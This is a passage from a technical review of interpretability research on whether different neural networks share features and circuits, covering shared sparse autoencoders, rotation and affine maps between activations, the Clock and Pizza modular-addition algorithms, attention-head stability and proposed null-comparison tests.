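| 4 | −2 | (0, 2) | (−0.25, 1.75) |

The affine map explains 91% of the variance. It can't do better because its predictions all lie on one line, while B's vectors lie on two lines that meet at a right angle. Two latents solve the problem exactly. The first is active when A's coordinate is positive, and the second when it is negative. B's decoder writes them along its first and second axes. A linear reading followed by ReLU recovers the same latents from either network, so if features are judged by their responses, the networks share both. But no rotation could match the two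 directions, even if A had a spare second coordinate, because they are 180 degrees apart in A and 90 in B.

The size of the shared code's advantage is less certain than the twelve wins suggest, because the shared code uses information about its target that the ridge map lacks. The target model helps select the active latents, and the code is rescaled using the size of the target's own encoding. In earlier runs, replacing this rescaling with one learned constant per model lowered the explained variance from 0.602 to 0.545, a loss about half as large as the average advantage over the ridge map.

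In a cleaner test, Ognev and colleagues used only the source model to select the latents and kept a fixed scale for each pair. They inserted the decoded vectors into the target model and scored its predictions, with 0 meaning that every activation vector equals the mean and 1 meaning no damage. The score averaged 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the target's own code. The predicted probabilities changed more than these scores imply, with about twice the KL divergence. These results show that a nonlinear code transfers most of what the target needs for its predictions, but they give no score for the ridge map on this test.

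They did compare a rotation with a looser map when they attached a new model to the finished dictionary. One method mapped the new model's activations to Qwen3's stream, used Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and mapped the result back. With ridge maps, the looser kind, this reached 69% of a dedicated SAE's explained variance for Gemma and 67% for the newer Qwen3.5-2B. Procrustes maps, which are rotations, scored lower in every case, by an unreported amount. Training a new encoder and decoder for each model instead reached 98% and 97%.

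The arrangement of the decoder directions is also evidence against a rotation. A rotation would preserve every distance between them, so RSA, the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances, would be 1. For the latents that all four models use, it was 0.31, clearly above the 0.00 for shuffled pairs. The arrangements therefore have something in common, and noise may account for part of the shortfall from 1.

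### Whether joint training creates the agreement

Training several networks' encoders and decoders together could produce agreement that the networks would not show on their own. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages what two of their three tests of sharing measure, namely that the models select the same latents and that the latents have similar activities. When they removed the penalty for reconstructing other models badly, the explained variance between models fell from 0.602 to 0.042, while each model's reconstruction of itself hardly changed.

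Their main reply is to select each model's latents independently at test time. The table gives the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models.

| Dictionary | All models select together | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | not applicable | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | not applicable | 0.428 |

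The figure of 0.785 is 1.8 times the 0.428 for separate SAEs, even though each latent in a separate SAE could be matched with its best partner. SPARC's result shows that the test can expose agreement that depends on the models selecting latents together. However, SPARC's median of zero overstates the failure, because most of the latents in that median rarely fire. On a typical token, SPARC's four models still have 49 of their 128 selected latents in common, compared with 59 for SharedSAE and about 3 by chance.

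Selection alone doesn't fully answer the objection, because training has already made the encoders agree by then. But if two networks had no information in common, joint training could not enable one to predict the other's activations on passages that neither the encoders nor the decoders had seen. The cross-reconstruction scores come from such passages, so the networks do share information.

But joint training can influence how the dictionary divides that information into latents. Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained SAEs often learn different latents even on one network, and a plane of activation space can have several equally good sets of latents. A joint loss favours a set that works for every network. The success of joint training shows that such a set exists, but other sets may suit each network equally well.

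The results for separate SAEs fit this interpretation. Two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds had a median best correlation of 0.770, and SAEs trained on different models had 0.450 in a similar test. SharedSAE's 0.785 across four models is about as high as the correlation between two SAEs trained on the same model. Matching features between separate dictionaries probably understates what the models have in common. But a joint dictionary can make one way of dividing activations into features look natural when it is only convenient.

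Ognev and colleagues think this objection doesn't apply to their test of attaching new models to the frozen dictionary. The four original encoders and decoders stay fixed, so the new model can't influence what the latents mean. Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer made none of the original four models, reached 101% of the explained variance of its own dedicated SAE. This is good evidence that the dictionary doesn't only suit the models it was trained on. However, the new encoder is still trained to select the same latents as the original models, so the agreement is still a result of training.

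Evidence that doesn't come from the loss function is more independent. Ognev and colleagues obtained separate descriptions of 90 latents, each based on the text that activated the latent most strongly in one model. For 88 of the latents, all four descriptions named the same concept. The latents were chosen partly because their activities correlated well, so the rate for the whole dictionary may be lower. A latent's effects agreed much less across models. When the researchers added a latent's decoder direction to two models, the 30 tokens it promoted most had a median overlap of 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. Part of the disagreement is superficial, since a latent for geological strata promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

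### Shared dimensions in vision networks

Vision networks vary more in design and training task than these language models do. Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks and found that networks with different architectures and tasks share a set of dimensions for representing natural images. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on how closely it resembled human brain activity measured by fMRI. Some of the shared dimensions in later layers seem to represent higher-level properties than the edges and curves in Olah and colleagues' original evidence.

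*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) took 50 dimensions from each of 162 models, 8,100 in all, and gave each dimension a universality score. It found a set of interpretable dimensions that recur across models. These dimensions predicted the activity of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex and people's judgments of which objects are similar.

The core has fewer than ten dimensions, out of the hundreds or thousands in a layer. Whole-network similarity scores can depend mostly on a few dominant directions, so an unchanged resemblance to the brain doesn't show that the other dimensions are unimportant or that they match between networks. The result supports a shared core, but at a much coarser level than the thousands of latents in a language model's dictionary.

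### Rotation, affine map or nonlinear code

A rotation is still a reasonable first approximation for networks that differ only in seed. In the ResNet-18 test, it left about a fifth of the variance unexplained, in a layer where a few directions probably dominate. McCann's much lower firing correlations suggest that a rotation leaves more unexplained in a language model, though his unusual SAEs could also have lowered the correlations. It is not yet known whether an affine map would close that gap, because neither McCann nor Chen and colleagues fitted both kinds of map to the same pair of networks.

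The evidence is clearer for networks of different design. A rotation cannot map between networks of different widths, and Ognev and colleagues got better results from ridge maps than from Procrustes maps. Affine maps carry probes, some steering vectors and many structural latents, but lose a good deal in stitching. They were not guaranteed to work even this well, because the theorem of Roeder and colleagues establishes a linear map only at the last layer of models that make the same predictions, whereas Chen and colleagues fitted their maps at earlier layers of models that differ in accuracy.

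A nonlinear code does better still, although some of its measured advantage comes from information about the target. If the code could compute any function, a match would mean almost nothing. SharedSAE's encoders are much more limited, because each latent takes one linear reading of a model's activations and then applies ReLU and a selection step. Its results therefore support the view that models of different design have many features that respond to the same text, though the angles between those features' directions differ from model to model.

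## Whether circuits are the same, not only features

Two networks have the same circuit only if they have the same features and connect them with the same weights. This is easy to confuse with two looser kinds of agreement. Networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. They follow the same algorithm if they take the same steps at some coarser level of description, even with different features or weights. A network that has memorised every sum below 100 and a network that adds digit by digit compute the same function on those sums but use different algorithms.

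### Weights between features don't depend on coordinates

Circuits can be compared even when two networks have no coordinates in common, because the weight from one feature to another is a single number that doesn't depend on the coordinates.

Suppose that one feature enters the residual stream along the direction d. An attention head reads the stream with a matrix V and writes back to it with a matrix O. A later feature has the reading direction e. The weight from the first feature to the second through this head is

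w = eᵀ O V d.

If we rotate the whole stream by Q, then d becomes Qd and e becomes Qe. The head's reading matrix becomes VQᵀ and its writing matrix becomes QO. The new weight is

(Qe)ᵀ (QO) (VQᵀ) (Qd) = eᵀ O V d,

because each QᵀQ is the identity. Here is an example with the 53-degree rotation and a head whose combined matrix OV turns (x, y) into (y, 2x).

| | Original network | Rotated network |
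|---|---|---|
| First feature's writing direction | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| The same vector after the head | (1, 4) | (−2.6, 3.2) |
| Second feature's reading direction | (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 1.1) |
| Weight between the features | 3 | 3 |

We have to apply the rotation to everything. If we combined the original reading direction with the rotated network's vector, we would get −2.6 + 1.6 = −1, which means nothing in either network.

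An invertible linear map cancels in the same way, as long as the reading directions are transformed by its inverse transpose. So two networks could have quite different angles between their features and still have the same weights connecting those features.

This makes the second step of Olah and colleagues' 2020 test practical. A researcher can match features by their responses, compute the table of weights within each network, and compare the two tables. Doubling a feature's activity and halving its outgoing weights leaves its effect on later features unchanged, so the researcher should first rescale the features to the same typical activity. Each weight also describes only one path. A feature can influence another through several heads, each head moves information only where it attends, and a ReLU layer on the path passes on only what its active neurons carry.

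The cancellation follows from rotating all the weights, and finding a rotation that fits the activations isn't enough to guarantee it. McCann predicts that activations will look universal after alignment but weights will not, and that tools defined on activations will transfer better than those defined on weights. The mismatched matrix entries he reports may only reflect a poor alignment. The weak correlations he reports between the effects of removing components are harder to dismiss, because those effects don't depend on the coordinates of the stream.

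### Composing reshufflings

The most complete comparisons of circuits come from small mathematical tasks, where researchers can work out nearly everything a network does. Chughtai and colleagues found a common method in networks trained to compose the elements of seven groups. The method uses group representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their composition.

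Adding hours on a clock is a simple case. The number k corresponds to a rotation by 30k degrees. To add 10 and 3, the network combines rotations of 300 and 90 degrees into one of 390 degrees, which is the same as 30. It then scores each possible answer c by undoing c's rotation and taking the trace of the rotation that remains. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, so answer 1 scores 2, answer 2 scores about 1.73, and answer 7 scores −2. The right answer always scores highest because undoing its rotation leaves an angle of 0, where the trace is largest.

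The group of reshufflings of five objects has 120 elements and six nontrivial representations that a network could use. The simplest, the sign, is 1 if a reshuffling takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses 4-by-4 matrices. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 7 neurons handled the sign, 119 handled the standard representation and 2 never fired. Replacing the neurons' activity with the exact entries of the composed matrices reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation of the composed element raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

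They also read the weights as connections between features. After they changed coordinates on both sides, the map from neurons to outputs had the regular pattern of a trace calculation for two 4-by-4 matrices. Feature-to-feature weights allow this kind of comparison, since the raw matrix shows no such pattern.

Across 50 seeds, networks most often learned the sign and standard representations, but some learned two five-dimensional ones or a second four-dimensional one, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks learned two representations, and the others learned more. They learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one, even though the other performs better for the same total size of weights. Transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks despite having more parameters. This is only weak universality, because two networks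 that use the same general algorithm can have different features and therefore different circuits.

Researchers disagree even about which algorithm the networks learn. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on reshufflings of five and six objects and found a different algorithm, one that uses subgroups and cosets, which split a group into equal blocks. For example, 24 of the 120 reshufflings of five objects put object 1 in third place. These 24 form a coset, and knowing that the answer lies in it rules out the other 96. Since two teams can examine the same task in detail and disagree about the algorithm, a claim that two networks share one is only as reliable as the analysis of each network.

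### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that networks can learn different algorithms even for addition with wraparound. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, and compared a standard model with one whose attention was constant. Both models usually arranged the 59 numbers on circles, placing the number a at (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The two models then used these circles to compute the sum in different ways.

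The standard model followed what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. It adds the angles of the two numbers, as in the clock example above. This requires multiplying sines and cosines, which attention makes possible because its weights depend on the inputs and multiply what it moves. For each candidate answer c, the score is

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The model with constant attention followed the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 0 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all lie on one line through the centre, at 15 degrees, because the three sums have the same answer. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score is approximately

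|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the score for the right answer depend on how far apart the two numbers are.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the Pizza algorithm can't identify the right answer. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention model had 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three.

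Zhong and colleagues had good evidence for the difference. After they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention model's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They also compared how a small change to each number's embedding affected a score. The effects were 99% similar in the constant-attention model and 33% similar in the standard one. When they gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later.

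If this reading is right, the two networks have the same input features and the same function but different circuits. Networks trained on this task also vary more than the two named algorithms can describe. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task met the researchers' strict criterion for a circular arrangement, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work.

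### One algorithm at a coarser level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this with breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of points, which is the same whether a programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue.

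Their abstract algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90, because 91 is 7 × 13 and the two factors share no divisor greater than 1. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers with that remainder, and only 10 is in both cosets.

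A neuron whose activity follows a wave around the circle can do something similar. After ReLU, it fires only for answers near the peaks of its wave. These answers form exact cosets if the wave's frequency divides the modulus. Otherwise, they form what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together once the circle is relabelled to match the wave. One frequency leaves several plausible answers, but neurons with different frequencies leave different sets, and adding their outputs singles out the right answer.

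This description makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If m frequencies are chosen at random for a modulus n, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in trained Clock, Pizza and simpler networks. In most settings, they could also replace neurons with fitted waves without lowering accuracy.

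The prediction matters because any two correct networks will fit a description that is coarse enough. "Adds two numbers and takes the remainder" fits them all but doesn't explain how they do it. The approximate remainder algorithm rules out more, but it has an exception. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59) rather than a handful. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or a learned embedding removes the exception, but they don't know why. They also propose that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. This would fit Stander and colleagues' result, though McCracken and colleagues had not tested groups between the extremes of addition and general reshuffling.

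A follow-up by some of the same authors, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, makes the stronger claim that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it doesn't occur in practice. It examines the inputs to groups of neurons with the same frequency, including those in Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions explain more than 99% of the variance, and the points form a filled disc, as the midpoints in the Pizza algorithm do, whereas the Clock would put them on a circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, the pairs of numbers that neurons responded to most strongly were also distributed similarly in standard and constant-attention models, though the difference was statistically significant.

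This is good evidence that the two designs represent the sum in a similar way at that point, but it doesn't show that they have the same circuits. One network reaches the disc with attention that depends on the input, and the other with constant attention. The differences Zhong and colleagues found in how the scores respond to each input also still need an explanation.

The follow-up also broadens the idea of sameness. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, produce a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions. The disc is a linear projection of this torus, and the follow-up treats both as members of one universal class. But the projection can't be undone, so the two representations are different by the criterion of invertible linear maps. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the projection sends both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 to the centre of the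 disc, although they are separate points on the torus.

The table sets out how the verdict on Clock and Pizza networks changes with the level of description.

| Level of description | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Function | Same: both compute the remainder of a + b |
| Abstract algorithm | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Steps of the calculation | Different according to Zhong and colleagues, largely the same according to the 2025 follow-up |
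| Weights between features | Attention depends on the inputs in one design and is constant in the other |

Which answer is right depends on the purpose of the comparison. Predicting whether both networks will fail on the same inputs requires comparing their steps, because a Pizza, unlike a Clock, is weak where two numbers are nearly opposite. Someone who wants to edit one network with instructions worked out on the other needs to compare their weights.

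### Circuits in language models up to 2024

In language models, researchers usually describe circuits more coarsely, as connected attention heads and feed-forward layers. The best-known recurring component is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head attends to "Lovelace" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Earlier work found that these heads appear after about 2 to 5 billion tokens of training in models of all sizes.

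In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues confirmed this for most of the Pythia models they examined. They then tracked the circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

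They studied one task in more detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". At the end of training, Pythia-160M's induction heads detected the repeated name, other heads passed on this information, and "name-mover" heads used it to attend to the remaining name and copy it.

Individual heads often changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. But the steps stayed the same, and Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected type of head. The share was generally above 50% at every checkpoint in every model they tested, and it was above 70% for the final step.

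The models share an algorithm, but the details differ even within the Pythia family. Larger models also used heads that detect duplicate tokens, while Pythia-160M did not. Heads that suppress repeated words helped with the task in Pythia, although they had hurt performance in the model where researchers first described the circuit. All the Pythia models share their training data and much of their design, and Tigges and colleagues did not compare models trained from different random seeds. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

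### Comparisons across seeds and models since 2025

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared training runs of a small model with four different seeds at a coarse level. It mapped how different kinds of token affect the model's attention heads and found strikingly similar large-scale patterns in all four runs. It also found differences but did not trace their source.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 50 seeds for most and 5 for the largest. For each head, they made a table of the attention weights from each token to every earlier one. The tables are indexed by tokens rather than coordinates, so they can be compared directly between networks. They measured the cosine similarity between two heads' tables, found each head's best match in the same layer of another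 network, and averaged the best-match similarities over networks.

In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Using AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) separately, made heads more alike in the deeper models with almost no change in performance. In later layers, the heads that recurred least tended to matter more for predictions, though these correlations were small and noisy.

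The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two unrelated heads can have similar tables. Suppose one head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, and another always attends to the previous token. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n),

if the first token attends to itself. That is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. A score of 0.70 could therefore mean very little on short prompts. The formula also shows that the score between two fixed heads can fall as prompts get longer, so the sharp drop that Bali and colleagues found between 5 and 50 tokens need not mean that longer prompts expose more instability. And they found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, which makes it easier to find a good match there.

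Bali and colleagues also conclude that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the stream with CKA, which a few dominant directions can push close to 1, so its scores can't be compared directly with those for the heads. The idea is still plausible, since different heads can add up to the same result. Even matching attention tables would not prove that circuits match, because the tables show where a head moves information from but not what it moves.

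*What, Where, and How* (2026) separates these questions in a comparison of two code models on two languages. Both models had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, which varied with the task. But the models processed a concept in different layers, and its circuit built up differently across them. The paper concludes that universality is "a property of content, not of computational organisation". Under the definition used here, two circuits can be the same even if they are at different depths, because the same features could have the same weights between them in other layers. The difference in how circuits build up is more relevant, but a comparison of only two models can't show whether it comes from the data, the design or the seed.

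Comparisons of this kind also need a ceiling, as comparisons of SAE latents do, because circuits vary even within one model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched each of five models repeatedly for the circuit behind one task, with different inputs each time. The connections common to a model's circuits retained 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M, but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. These shared connections still did far better than random sets of the same size, and the remaining connections achieved nothing without them. Low overlap between two large models is therefore weak evidence that their circuits differ.

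None of these studies matched fine-grained features between separately trained language models and then compared the weights connecting those features, so the second step of the 2020 test has still not been done for language models.

### Shared features with different weights

Two networks can have the same features without having the same circuits, and a difference in architecture can be enough to cause this. Pythia and Mamba, for example, have many latents with similar responses, but Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't have a copy of any Pythia circuit that uses them.

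The inference can also fail in two networks of identical design whose features match perfectly. Suppose both networks have features for cats, dogs and animals, along three perpendicular directions, and cats and dogs are the only animals in the data. Each network also has a later feature for pets. Network 1 computes it by adding the cat and dog features, while network 2 computes it from the animal feature.

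| Input | Cat, dog and animal features | Pet feature in network 1 | Pet feature in network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, with the animal feature set to zero | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

On every real input, all four features agree, and the two networks' activation vectors are identical even without a rotation. But the reading weights are (1, 1, 0) in network 1 and (0, 0, 1) in network 2. Their difference, (1, 1, −1), is perpendicular to every activation vector that occurs, so it can be detected only by inspecting the weights or intervening, as the last row shows, and not by comparing activations. A similar difference in weights, with no effect on the activations that occur, could explain how McCann's networks had similar activations after a rotation but different weights.

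Training may remove some of this slack. If weight decay acts on the reading weights, it favours the smallest ones that work, which in this example are (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). This would pull both networks towards the same circuit. It may also partly explain why AdamW made attention heads more alike in Bali and colleagues' experiments, although they did not test this.

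## Experiments that would decide between the notions of sameness

For two language models that differ only in random seed, four hypotheses about their activations are still open. Under literal sameness, the same direction represents the same feature in both. Under rotational sameness, one rotation turns network A's activation vector for every token into network B's. Under linear sameness, the map between them must also stretch some directions. Under statistical sameness, a rotation gives the two sets of activation vectors similar distributions, with high and low variance in the same directions, but the vectors for any given token don't correspond.

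The rotation proposal relies mainly on the explained variance of a transferred SAE, which can be high under both rotational and statistical sameness. The tests below can distinguish the two.

### Null comparisons

A null comparison repeats a measurement after removing whatever the measurement is supposed to detect. In the easiest version, researchers shuffle the tokens, pairing A's vector for each token with B's vector for some other token, then refit the rotation and recompute the score. Shuffling preserves each network's means and covariances and destroys only the correspondence between tokens. If the networks are the same only statistically, the score should hardly change, so a large drop would refute that hypothesis. If the score does hardly change, it is not evidence for the other three hypotheses. Random noise with the networks' own covariance can also serve as a null comparison, and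 McCann's toy SAEs reconstructed such noise almost as well as they did rotated activations.

Untrained networks are a harder baseline to beat. They have learned nothing, but they process the same text, and each gives every token its own random starting vector. By a rough calculation, a rotation can map 100 random directions in a 512-dimensional space onto another 100 closely enough to explain about 90% of the variance. A hundred common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up a large part of ordinary text, so this rotation would work on new text too. A trained pair's score is evidence about learned features only if it is clearly higher than an untrained pair's.

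Common measures of SAE quality can fail this check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from the text that activated it most, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens really activated it. In many settings, the SAEs for trained and random networks had similar scores and reconstruction quality. In a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the descriptions did little better than chance.

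Latents in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The gap in description scores was also wider for small models such as Pythia-70M. Still, latents that detect a single token tend to match well across networks, so some of the agreement between trained networks may come from the text alone.

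A third comparison uses two networks with the same architecture and tokens but different training data, such as English prose and computer code. Both could learn features for numbers or brackets, so this is not a pure null. But if the prose and code networks matched as well as two prose networks, the score could not depend much on what each network learned from its own data.

### The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

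Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) holds that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different media, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Yao and Feucht summarise the reasons: few representations suit many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find them, and training favours simple solutions.

The best-known evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap was larger for better language models.

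In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) recomputed such scores with the pairing shuffled. For measures built on all pairwise similarities, including CKA and Procrustes distances, chance similarity grows with the number of coordinates per input. Two unrelated sets of random vectors with 768 coordinates, compared on 1,024 inputs, have a CKA of about 0.43. Wide models therefore look more alike than narrow ones. Deep models also look more alike than shallow ones, because researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers, and having more pairs makes a high score by chance more likely. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the convergence in these global measures largely disappeared, but the agreement about nearest neighbours remained.

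In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that this remaining agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 images in the collection, two models may share a nearest neighbour because there is nothing closer. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models for the same medium kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection does not by itself eliminate agreement. The overlap between vision and language held steady when the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection, about the same share as ten neighbours out of 1,024. Both kinds of model place cars near cars, but the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make.

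The result also depends on the similarity measure. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as much as two vision models did when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as much when measured by RSA. Three dominant directions accounted for 80% of the CKA score. A few directions could also dominate a comparison of two networks trained from different seeds.

### Fitting on one text and scoring on another

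To find out which group of transformations relates networks A and B, researchers could fit the best permutation, rotation and affine map from A's activations to B's on one set of documents, then measure how much of the variance in B's per-token activations each map explains on other documents. The two sets should not share documents, because neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations. The rotation should also include an adjustable scale factor, because normalisation divides by the length of the residual stream vector, so doubling everything written to the stream leaves the output unchanged.

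The affine map fits the text used for fitting at least as well as the rotation does. In 512 dimensions it has 262,656 free parameters, about twice as many as the rotation. If tokens were independent, estimating an affine map from n of them would multiply its error on new text by about n/(n − 512). This adds less than 1% to the error for 65,536 tokens but doubles it for 1,024. Real tokens are not independent, so the practical check is to add text until the scores on new documents stop changing.

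Under literal sameness, one network's unchanged activations should predict the other's as well as any fitted map does. Under rotational sameness, the rotation should explain nearly all the variance and the affine map should add almost nothing, so a clear advantage for the affine map on new text would refute it. Linear sameness fails if even the affine map leaves much of the variance unexplained. Under statistical sameness, none of the maps would predict the activations on individual tokens.

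An affine map fitted by regression can appear to rescale a direction when the two networks' readings along it are imperfectly correlated, because regression shrinks its predictions where the fit is poor. Fitting maps from A to B and from B to A helps distinguish this shrinkage from a real difference in size. If a direction in B has 0.8 times its size in A, the map from A to B multiplies it by 0.8 and the map back multiplies it by 1.25. If the direction has the same size in both networks but the two readings correlate at only 0.8, both maps multiply it by 0.8.

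McCann describes no separate text for scoring, but with so many tokens the missing affine map matters more.

### One rotation for the whole residual stream

If two networks differ only by the residual stream's exact symmetry, a rotation fitted after layer 2 must also work after layer 5. McCann fits a separate rotation at each of seven positions, which allows seven times as many parameters as the symmetry does.

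The test fits one rotation to all positions together and compares it with the seven separate rotations on new text. Each position should count equally, or the layers with the longest activation vectors will dominate the fit. Rotational sameness predicts that the shared rotation does about as well. If it does much worse, the two networks are not rotated copies of each other, though their geometry might still be similar layer by layer. Linear sameness does not predict this, because stretching the stream is not a symmetry and the best map could change from layer to layer.

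One can also compare the fitted rotations directly. Two unrelated rotations in 512 dimensions are typically about 32 apart. The comparison should cover only directions in which the activations vary substantially, because the fit rotates unused directions arbitrarily. McCann's 56 fitted matrices would be enough for a first look, without new training.

A rotation that fits one layer will partly fit neighbouring layers automatically, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it. The vector after layer 3 is still largely the vector after layer 2, so the same rotation would mostly fit both even if the two networks' third layers added unrelated vectors. A stricter test fits the rotation to the stream and scores it on what each layer adds.

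### Full reconstruction without a matching feature

In a hypothetical example, two networks process the same 1,000 tokens, and each has two features that are either off (0) or on (1). An SAE trained on network A has one latent for each axis and reconstructs A's activations perfectly. Network B stores its two features along the negative axes, so its activation vectors are (−1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, −1) or (0, 0).

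Each feature is on for 100 tokens. Feature 1 of A and feature 1 of B overlap on 19 tokens, and feature 2 of A and feature 2 of B also overlap on 19. Every other pair of features overlaps on exactly 10 tokens, the number expected by chance.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Explained variance of A's SAE on B, without rotation | −0.11 |
| Explained variance of A's SAE on B, after the Procrustes fit | 1.00 |
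| Correlation between feature 1 in A and feature 1 in B | 0.10 |
| Correlation between feature 2 in A and feature 2 in B | 0.10 |
| Share of A's variance that the best affine map from B explains | 0.01 |

Before the rotation, the SAE receives only negative numbers and zeros, so it always outputs (0, 0), which is a worse reconstruction than predicting the mean. The weak excess overlap is just enough to fit the right rotation, a half turn. This moves B's vectors to where the SAE can reconstruct them perfectly, even though a feature in one network explains only 1% of the variance of its counterpart in the other.

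Shuffling the tokens would not expose the problem here. A fit to shuffled tokens would lose the excess overlap that points to the half turn, and would usually give a worse reconstruction, so the true pairing would beat the null. But beating a null shows only that the networks share something, and in the last three rows of the table they share very little.

In practice, reconstruction can also converge before SAEs trained from different seeds learn similar features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained with limited computation can appear to have converged while their decoder directions across seeds are within 1.5% of the similarity expected of random dictionaries. Longer training makes the directions more similar, but agreement lags behind on what the latents respond to and what they do.

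### Scoring features against a ceiling

We can test individual features by training SAEs independently on both networks, pairing their latents, and measuring how often paired latents fire on the same tokens. This score needs a floor from a null comparison and a ceiling from comparing two SAEs trained on the same network. The score between networks can then be usefully summarized as a fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling.

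Wang and colleagues' scores for Pythia give a rough example. In the comparison with Mamba, random SAEs would almost never have averaged above 0.196. If that is the floor, two Pythia runs, which score 0.725, are (0.725 − 0.196)/(0.806 − 0.196), or about 87%, of the way to the ceiling of 0.806. This is encouraging for universality, but the calculation involves no rotation.

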